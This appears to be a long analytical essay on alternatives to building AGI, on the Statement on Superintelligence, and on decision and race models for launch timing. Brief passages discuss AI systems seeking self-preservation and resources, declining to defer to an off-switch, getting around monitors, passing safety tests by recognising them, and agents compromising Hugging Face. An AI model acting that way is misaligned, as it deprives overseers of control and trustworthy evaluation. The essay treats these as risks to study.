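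The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Universities were the main employer or affiliation for 67%, and corporate research for 19%. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 77% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Few people would say they want a system with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. Someone who hopes to build AGI as soon as it is safe enough could easily choose the first option, and so could someone who thinks nobody should ever build it. The result shows that most respondents did not want to pursue AGI without regard to risk, but it does not show that they wanted a different goal.

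### Writing control into the goal

Some people would make control part of the goal. This makes the goal much more likely to be worth reaching, but it also makes it harder to tell when developers have reached it, because assessors have to establish control as well as capability. The table gives rough ratings for AGI and seven alternatives on the three requirements for a finish line.

| Goal | Recognisable? | Settles something? | Worth crossing? |
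|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Poorly | Little | Unknown while control is uncertain |
| Beneficial machines (Russell) | Poorly | Yes, if anyone could confirm it | Almost by definition |
| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | Within one domain | Little | Yes, if control holds |
| Superintelligence under the 2025 Statement | Partly | Yes, it lifts a prohibition | Probably |
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | Partly | Little | Probably |
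| AI services (Drexler) | No end point | No | Depends on the service |
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | Yes, for a specific tool | Yes, for a specific problem | Usually |
| Viatopia (MacAskill) | Poorly | In theory | Almost by definition |

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants to change what researchers mean by success. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* defines a machine as intelligent if its actions achieve its objectives, and as beneficial if its actions achieve ours. A machine can be intelligent without being beneficial if people specify its objective badly, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The safety chapter of the AAAI report, which Russell co-chaired, adds that machines with almost any objective would have a reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

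Russell's solution is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he co-wrote, explains why such a machine might let people switch it off. In a simple version, the machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of helping a person by 10 points and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. If the machine acts immediately, the average result is 2 points, and if it switches itself off, the result is zero. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly gives the best average, 6 points, because that person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

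The main objection is that a machine's incentive to defer to a person can disappear. If an action's possible gain and loss are equal, waiting for the person's decision is better than acting only when the person's probability of judging the action correctly is higher than the machine's confidence that it is good. A machine that was 99% confident would defer only to someone it expected to be right more than 99% of the time.

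Supporters can reply that a machine that understands our preferences well does little harm by acting on them, and that developers should keep it from becoming too certain. But assessors then have to check that its confidence is justified and agree on what "beneficial" means, which philosophers dispute, as the AAAI chapter acknowledges. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a machine had met Russell's condition for billions of people who want different things.

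Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposes a narrower goal. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced systems that always serve people, focus on particular problems and tend to be specific to one domain. These systems would have limits and would not be highly autonomous. Suleyman called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission" in an interview for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

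It is unclear whether this would still be superintelligence. A system that outperforms every doctor at diagnosis but does little else is too narrow for the usual meaning of the word. If Microsoft builds a system broad enough to qualify, it will have the same control problem as everyone else. Suleyman accepts this. Windows Central's *Microsoft's vision for Humanist superintelligence* quotes him as saying that provable containment and alignment are still an urgent challenge, and that until people have an answer they should also consider routes away from superintelligence.

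A better defence is that several domain-specific systems could provide many of the benefits without anyone building a general one. A hospital could test whether a diagnostic system beats its specialists, so people could tell whether that part of the goal had been met. Nobody could confirm the promise that such systems will always serve people, because a finite number of tests can only put a limit on how often they fail. The company that set the goal would also judge whether it had kept its promise. A user of the forum LessWrong who reposted the essay as *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* expected others to accuse Suleyman of "safety washing", but thought it was an honest attempt to deal with the future.

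### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift the prohibition only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as varied as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the media figure Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

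Signatories disagree about whether the Statement calls for a ban. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. If developers can meet its conditions, the Statement works like the approval process for a new medicine, but if they can't, it is a permanent ban.

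The Statement also needs a definition of what it prohibits. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. "Most" is as ambiguous here as it is in definitions of AGI, and a regulator would have to decide what it means before telling a company to stop.

Scientific consensus is the harder condition to check. The signatories do not say which scientists count, how many must agree or how much risk is compatible with "safely". A government could settle these questions by appointing a panel, giving it a specific safety case to assess and requiring approval from, say, 90% of its members. The panel would still have to judge how a system would behave with the power to take control, when nobody had observed it in that position. Experts can also agree for bad reasons, for instance because few of them have studied the problem.

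O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers in a 2024 survey to name their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use. The question didn't measure how many had serious but lesser worries about control. A simple vote of AI researchers would still be a poor way to decide whether superintelligence was safe, because control is not the main concern for most of them.

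Public support is easier to measure. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers a poll of 2,000 US adults shortly before the Statement came out, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", including the claim that it might follow human-expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Their views on developing it were as follows:

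- 30% said nobody should ever develop it.
- About 34% said developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe.
- 16% gave ambiguous answers.
- 16% wanted development to continue through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the first two groups. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) makes this clear in its summary, but the press release for the Statement presents all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% chose development as quickly as possible, but the other 95% include undecided people and about 11% who were happy to leave the matter to normal business.

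If the 30% who said "never" kept their view, support could not rise above 70%, even after a convincing demonstration of safety. A government that took "strong public buy-in" to mean support from two-thirds of adults would have to persuade nearly everyone outside that 30%. Informing people about AI might not raise support. Of the respondents who knew most about current AI, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

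Two-thirds of people in the poll thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Many Americans apparently want the results of advanced AI but don't trust the way companies are building it.

*Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* reports that critics also ask who would enforce a prohibition and what would happen if some countries ignored it. These objections apply to the prohibition rather than to the conditions, which a single company could adopt for its own work.

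### Building a different kind of system

Other proposals are meant to make control easier by changing what developers build. Bengio told Hardin that people must first work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming anyone. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would explain the world without having goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A medical researcher could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, but the system would not order the drug, run a trial or try to bring about any particular result.

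The main objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. A user only has to ask which action is most likely to make money, take it, describe what happened and ask again. A short program could do this automatically.

Bengio and his colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a separate rule blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of one in 1,000, the rule would block an action with an estimated risk of one in 200. Assessors can check ordinary predictions fairly easily, because about 90% of the statements that a system rates as 90% likely should be true. The guardrail most needs accurate estimates for rare disasters, but those are much harder to check.

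Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could reach superhuman ability as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than as one agent with lasting goals. One service might design a circuit, another test it and a third look for security flaws. Some services would develop new services, so even recursive self-improvement would not need a single system with the goal of improving itself.

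Critics reply that customers will prefer agents, because an agent can complete a whole project without anyone having to connect the services. The market has largely moved toward agents. OpenAI sells Astra as a system that can operate almost any program on a user's computer. But a company can still use a general model in narrow roles. It could give each copy one task, a time limit and no memory of other tasks, and have separate copies check the work. Assessors could verify those limits far more easily than the model's values. Copies might still cooperate in unintended ways, particularly if they all come from the same model. Drexler's idea is a useful direction for design, but it has no point at which the work would be finished.

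In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence in AI systems. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are strong in all three, and wants developers to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent at one task but not general, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive.

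The case for Tool AI conflicts with the argument that AI is useful because it is general. If developing a drug takes one system that can work independently across many fields, people who use only tools will get the drug later or not at all. Aguirre's side can answer that human researchers can provide the missing generality or autonomy, and that the lower risk may justify the delay. The delay would probably vary a lot by use. A biologist with a good protein model loses little, while a company that wants to automate its whole accounts department loses most of the benefit it wanted.

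Users could also remove the limits by connecting a tool to other software. Aguirre would therefore restrict the computing power that developers can use and increase their liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Regulators can measure computing power, but more efficient methods would let developers do more within the same limit.

Of all these goals, specific tools make the best endpoints. "A test that detects this cancer a year earlier" is clearly worth having, and people could recognise when the project had succeeded. It also fits Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' demand for specific goals. But a government could pursue any number of such projects and still not know what to do about the general agents that companies already sell.

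### Goals for society

The philosopher William MacAskill would choose a goal for society instead of one for a machine. *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes his definition of "viatopia" as a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. Viatopia is a stage on the way to a good future, and people can aim for it without agreeing on what that future should look like. AGI might help bring about viatopia or prevent it, so AGI would be a means that society could adopt, delay or reject.

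Viatopia is an extremely vague goal, and it is unclear what anyone should do to bring it closer. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against working to improve the long-term future in this way is that people may not be able to make much progress.

MacAskill argues that people who want very different futures can still agree on what would keep those futures possible. His *Better Futures* lists practical areas of work, including collective decision-making, the rights of AI systems, the governance of space and preventing catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Assessors could check some of the conditions necessary for keeping those futures possible, such as whether voters can still remove a government or whether any one group could seize permanent power. But they couldn't show that these conditions were sufficient, because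 that would require predicting how well a society will choose over centuries.

Viatopia also has to last as long as people need it, because a society that can guide itself one year might lose that ability the next. It works better as a standard for judging other goals than as a goal itself. For example, people could ask a company that wants to build AGI how its plan would affect the public's ability to change course afterwards.

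### Why control is not enough

Better control over AI systems could make it easier for a small group to seize control of a country. Soldiers and officials have sometimes stopped a would-be dictator by refusing to carry out orders, but a group with enough obedient AI systems would not need their cooperation.

People could also lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them and without any AI system disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because governments need workers who pay taxes and companies need staff and customers. If one company replaces most of its staff with cheaper AI and its competitors have to do the same, the government collects less tax from wages and more from the owners of AI systems, so it has more reason to listen to those owners. They can then use their influence to get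 rules that favour further automation. Each of these decisions makes sense to the person who makes it.

One objection is that people can have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do not work, yet democratic governments pay close attention to them. But those governments still depend on other people who work. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments need less from their citizens. Many of these countries are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore probably survive this kind of change if people build them early enough. Nobody knows whether they would survive a much larger and faster change from AI.

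In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger is the knowledge that very capable systems could uncover, whoever controls them. Such a system might, for example, show its users how to make a devastating weapon from cheap materials. Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up its development. A developer with good control can make its own system refuse dangerous requests, but this protects people only if every other developer with a comparable system does the same.

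These arguments raise the probability of keeping control, *p*, that would justify building the system. In the earlier calculation, *p* had to exceed *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of keeping control and *H* is the harm of losing it. Let *D* be the average harm the system would do while under control, through concentrated power, lost influence or dangerous knowledge. The benefit of keeping control is then *B* − *D*, and *p* has to exceed *H*/(*B* − *D* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the threshold is 90% when *D* is zero and about 95% when *D* is half of *B*. If *D* is as large as *B*, building the system is not worthwhile even if people are certain to keep control of it.

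## Deciding whether to build now, wait or stop

Suppose a single developer has good reasons to want AGI and no rivals who might go ahead anyway. It can build now, work on safety first, or give up the project. The earlier rule, that the probability of keeping control must exceed *H*/(*B* + *H*), only covers the choice between building and not building. To choose a date, the developer also needs to know how fast the risk is falling and how much is lost with each year of delay.

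### An illustration

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the developer builds now, the chance of losing control is 20%. Each year of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, because some people die before they can benefit and other disasters may come first. Safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, so it falls from 20% to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

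If the current risk is *r*, building now is worth 1 − *r* on average, and building in a year is worth 0.99 × (1 − 0.9*r*). Waiting a year is better when *r* is above 0.01/0.109, or about 9.2%. The risk falls from 9.6% after seven years to 8.6% after eight, so the best time to launch is after eight years.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.800 |
| 4 | 13.1% | 0.835 |
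| 8 | 8.6% | 0.843 |
| 12 | 5.6% | 0.836 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.798 |

Launching four years too early or too late costs less than 0.01, so the exact date matters little.

Now suppose that safety work cuts the remaining risk by only a fiftieth each year. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 34%. At the same 20% risk as before, the developer should build now, because a year's work would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk while the delay would lose about 0.8 points of value. If safety work instead halved the risk every year, the best time to launch would be after four years. The speed at which control improves therefore matters as much as the present risk, and the longest waits come at intermediate speeds.

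### Bostrom's surgery patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops a much more detailed model of this kind. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

In the simplest version of the calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, so by this measure a risk of killing everyone of up to 97% is acceptable. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

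The timing version has four main variables:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, which is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years.

The expected number of remaining years of life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

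The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk is already below that level, launching immediately is best.

With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. This is much shorter than the eight years in the illustration, mainly because delay does more harm in Bostrom's model, where about 2.5% of people die each year. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

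Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The table shows how they change the best delay in two cases.

| Assumptions | Risk of 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | No delay |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Life is also twice as good after success | No delay | No delay |
| Each extra year of life also adds less value | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

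In the last column, the delay ranges from zero to 29 years only because the assumptions about what people value differ. The risk and the speed of safety work are the same throughout. A developer who quotes one of these figures is therefore also taking a position on how to value a very long life.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. This comes from a two-phase version of his model. Before AGI is possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can study the real system and use it to help with the research, so he expects a "safety windfall", a burst of rapid progress that soon slows down. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk is 20% today. Safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until AGI is possible, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months,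 then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause once AGI is possible is about nine months. If the developer could also speed up its work, it would do best to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been possible.

The windfall is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. The model also places all the AI risk at launch, so in the model researchers can study a finished AGI without danger that it escapes or takes control. That second assumption is hard to accept after OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face.

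### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for getting richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate *g* of 10% a year, with a chance *δ* of ending humanity for each year of use. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). Society should keep using the AI until

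*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so *v* is about 6.

As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from extra money, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If *γ* is above 1, wellbeing approaches a limit as consumption grows.

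With *δ* at 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should use the AI until *v* reaches 10. If *γ* is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If *γ* is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With *δ* at 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below *v*'s starting value of 6, so society should never start. Jones says both values of *δ* are "completely made up", but the decision depends on which is right.

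Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. Bostrom's high limits also come from longer lives. Very large risks look acceptable in both models mainly when AI greatly extends life, so a developer who relies on them needs evidence that its system would greatly extend life, not just speed up growth.

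Jones's model has no option to wait while safety improves, although Jones notes that waiting may be best. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best pauses, and the corrected code shows that some pauses are worthwhile.

### If failure is worse than never building

In the illustration, failure and never building are both worth zero. This roughly fits someone who will die soon anyway, but not a parent who wants their children to have a future, or anyone who cares about people not yet born.

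If failure is instead worth −9, the ratio of harm to benefit used earlier, and delay shrinks both gains and losses by 1% a year, building now is worth −1 on average. With the faster safety work, waiting is better until the risk falls below about 0.9%, which moves the best launch date from eight years away to 30. With the slower safety work, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 89 years.

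Bostrom's results are similarly sensitive to assumptions. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. The optimal delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Other readers pointed out that failure could be worse than death for people alive today, for example if a few people used obedient AI to enslave everyone else.

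Never building also becomes a serious option. If safety work could not bring the risk below 12%, the developer should give up the project, because this ratio implies a limit of 10%. In Bostrom's basic model, never launching is best only in an extreme case, such as when the risk is 99% and safety work cannot reduce it. With a discount of 3% a year, never launching is already best when the risk is 50% and cannot be reduced.

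Caring about future generations does not always favour a long wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers to humanity that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. In the paper's illustration, if the only downside of delay were a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, it would be worth waiting until the launch risk fell to about 1%, which would take 29 years.

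Jones found that if AI makes people rich but does not help them live longer, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, as one would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises to about 91%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. I would treat this result as a reason to distrust the model. Under its assumptions, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree.

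Bostrom's choice between superintelligence and a 40-year life expectancy is also too narrow. Ordinary medicine and more specialized AI tools might extend lives too, which would reduce deaths during a pause. Bostrom tests a case where the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is possible. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he does not estimate how likely such medical progress is, and one reader objected that the main analysis should have done so.

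### Whether waiting teaches anything

A year of delay reduces risk only if people learn something useful in that year. If safety researchers can make no progress without stronger models to study, a developer that stops building them loses time without reducing the risk, so its choice is between building now and never building.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single lab deciding whether to build, wait or stop. It separates the risk of taking the next step in capability, which stops during a pause, from the risk of having the current systems around, which continues. An extra month of safety research is worthwhile if it reduces the risk over the rest of development by more than the risk from current systems during that month. Building further first can make the research more productive and its results easier to apply to later systems, but the lab then takes those steps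 without the protection the research would have given.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developing AI to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a driver who has no idea where the edge is must stop, because slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough. Stopping is right for the driver, who can wait for the fog to lift, but it is less clear that uncertainty about AI will shrink while development is stopped. OpenAI's chief scientist doubts that anyone will soon explain how models generalise without help from more powerful AI.

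Researchers can probably still learn a lot from current systems. They can study how existing agents get around monitors, or why good behaviour fails to carry over to new tasks, without a stronger model. A sensible developer would do this work first and build the next system only when it can say what researchers would learn from it that they can't learn from existing ones.

People who follow the problem closely disagree about how much time would help. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Dario Amodei as saying that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, and in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence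 with high confidence. Part of the disagreement may be about how low the risk should be. Reducing it from 20% to 1% takes 29 years if it falls by a tenth each year, and five if it halves each year. Nobody has measured this rate, and a developer that wants to use a timing model should probably put more effort into measuring it than into refining its estimate of today's risk.

### Waiting for information before an irreversible step

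Delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the system safer, because the developer may learn how dangerous the system is. Suppose again that failure is worth −9. The risk of failure is either 2% or 38%, with equal probability, and a year of testing will show which. Building now is worth −1 on average, and never building is worth 0. Testing for a year and then building only if the risk is 2% is worth about 0.4, so the option to test first makes a project worthwhile that the developer should otherwise reject.

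The test is valuable only because its result can change the decision. If failure were worth 0, the developer would build whether the risk was 2% or 38%, and the year of testing would be wasted. Testing is also wasted when a company has already promised investors a launch date.

Irreversibility matters because a developer that could undo a launch could use the launch itself as the test. If the launch can't be undone, the developer loses the option to wait, whereas a developer that waits can usually still launch later. Economists have applied this reasoning to AI. Jones cites a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which shows that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible.

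Bostrom also models testing, starting with seven equally likely levels of risk from 1% to 99%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. The average risk is 50% before any tests and about 20% after a single pass. With tests available, the developer should launch after good results and wait after bad ones instead of fixing a date. Tests improved the average outcome in all eight scenarios. In one, the average wait rose from 3.9 years to about five and the risk at launch fell from 23% to 21%. In another, the wait fell from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rose slightly.

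These gains depend on dangerous systems failing the tests. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 99% risk passes once in a hundred attempts. A real system that recognised the test might pass every time. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is pessimistic about how much people can learn in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says he believes there is about a 50% chance that developing smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone.

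Waiting can also be irreversible. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause could become permanent. Bostrom worries about a developer that puts off the launch every time the date arrives. A developer can guard against repeated delay by writing down in advance which results would lead it to launch or wait, and when it will reconsider. The risk of a permanent pause is a reason to plan the pause carefully, but it would justify a launch that might kill everyone only if a permanent pause were very likely.

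### Objections to calculating at all

The calculations so far need a probability of failure. When that probability is uncertain, they can use its average. If the risk in the illustration is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the average is 20% and the best time to launch is still after eight years. But someone may have no good basis for weighting the possibilities and know only that the risk is between, say, 5% and 50%. With the faster safety work, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk is 5% and to wait 17 years if it is 50%.

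A developer can decide how long to wait without assigning probabilities. If it is cautious, it can plan for the worst case and wait 17 years. It can instead minimise regret, meaning the largest amount by which its choice could fall short of the best one. It would then wait eight years and fall about 0.05 short of the best choice at either end of the risk range. The eight-year wait matches the original answer by coincidence. Both rules still require a range for the risk and a rate of progress, so they don't help a developer who knows neither.

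A simple precautionary rule, never to take a step that might kill everyone, can be applied without these numbers. Its drawback, which Bostrom emphasises, is that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might have saved many of them. Supporters can answer that those deaths do not end humanity, while a failed launch might. If never building also carried a risk of extinction, the rule would forbid both building and not building, and people would still have to compare the probabilities.

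Others object to who makes the choice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that a surgery patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas in the paper a planner decides for everyone by adding up years of life. Bostrom replies that the analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't justify a developer launching without asking anyone, because a favourable average doesn't show that the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it.

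The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader noticed that the basic model would then justify killing almost 97% of people, with certainty, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that, so the model needs at least a limit on what some people may impose on others.

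In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the conclusion more bluntly, calling accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, and that his paper on its own does not support any particular policy. A developer that cites it as permission to hurry would claim more than Bostrom does.

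## Planning when rivals may not stop

In the earlier illustration, a developer with no rivals did best by waiting eight years, until the risk of losing control had fallen from 20% to 8.6%. If a rival will launch after two years, when the risk is 16.2%, everyone will face that risk even if the developer waits, so the developer's best choice now depends on what others do.

Rivalry also makes AGI look more like a finish line than it is. A company working alone has to ask what it wants AGI for, but a company in a race mainly wants to know whether it is ahead, and almost any shared label will do for judging that. Suppose one company announces AGI in March and another releases an equally capable model in June. The first company has won the race to AGI, but it still has the same rival and the same reasons to hurry with its next model. If it stopped at AGI, it would soon fall behind.

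Reaching AGI first would end the race only if everyone else then agreed to stop or the winner could stop them. Most arguments for a national race assume that the winner could.

### How competition wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the first formal models of an AI race. It uses these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
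- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

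The effect of competition is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an average payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts second place, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader cannot be any safer than that without tempting the second team to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and causes a disaster 60% of the time. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe.

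The table applies the model's formulas with *µ* set to 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the teams are, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting corners might change the result. A team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether it would.

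Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's model gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can keep level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they supported pacing in roughly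 this sense.

Whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *λ* be the effective rate of disaster in a race, *g* the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and permanent pacing is not stable.
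- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.
- Between those values, both are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. When safety research is faster, a smaller danger is enough to restrain the firms, because they give up less growth by pacing.

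In this model, firms' knowledge of each other's progress helps sustain pacing. A firm keeps pacing because its rival would notice if it sped up and would start racing too. If firms hide new models until release, one can build a lead before the other responds, and a long enough delay can make firms stop pacing.

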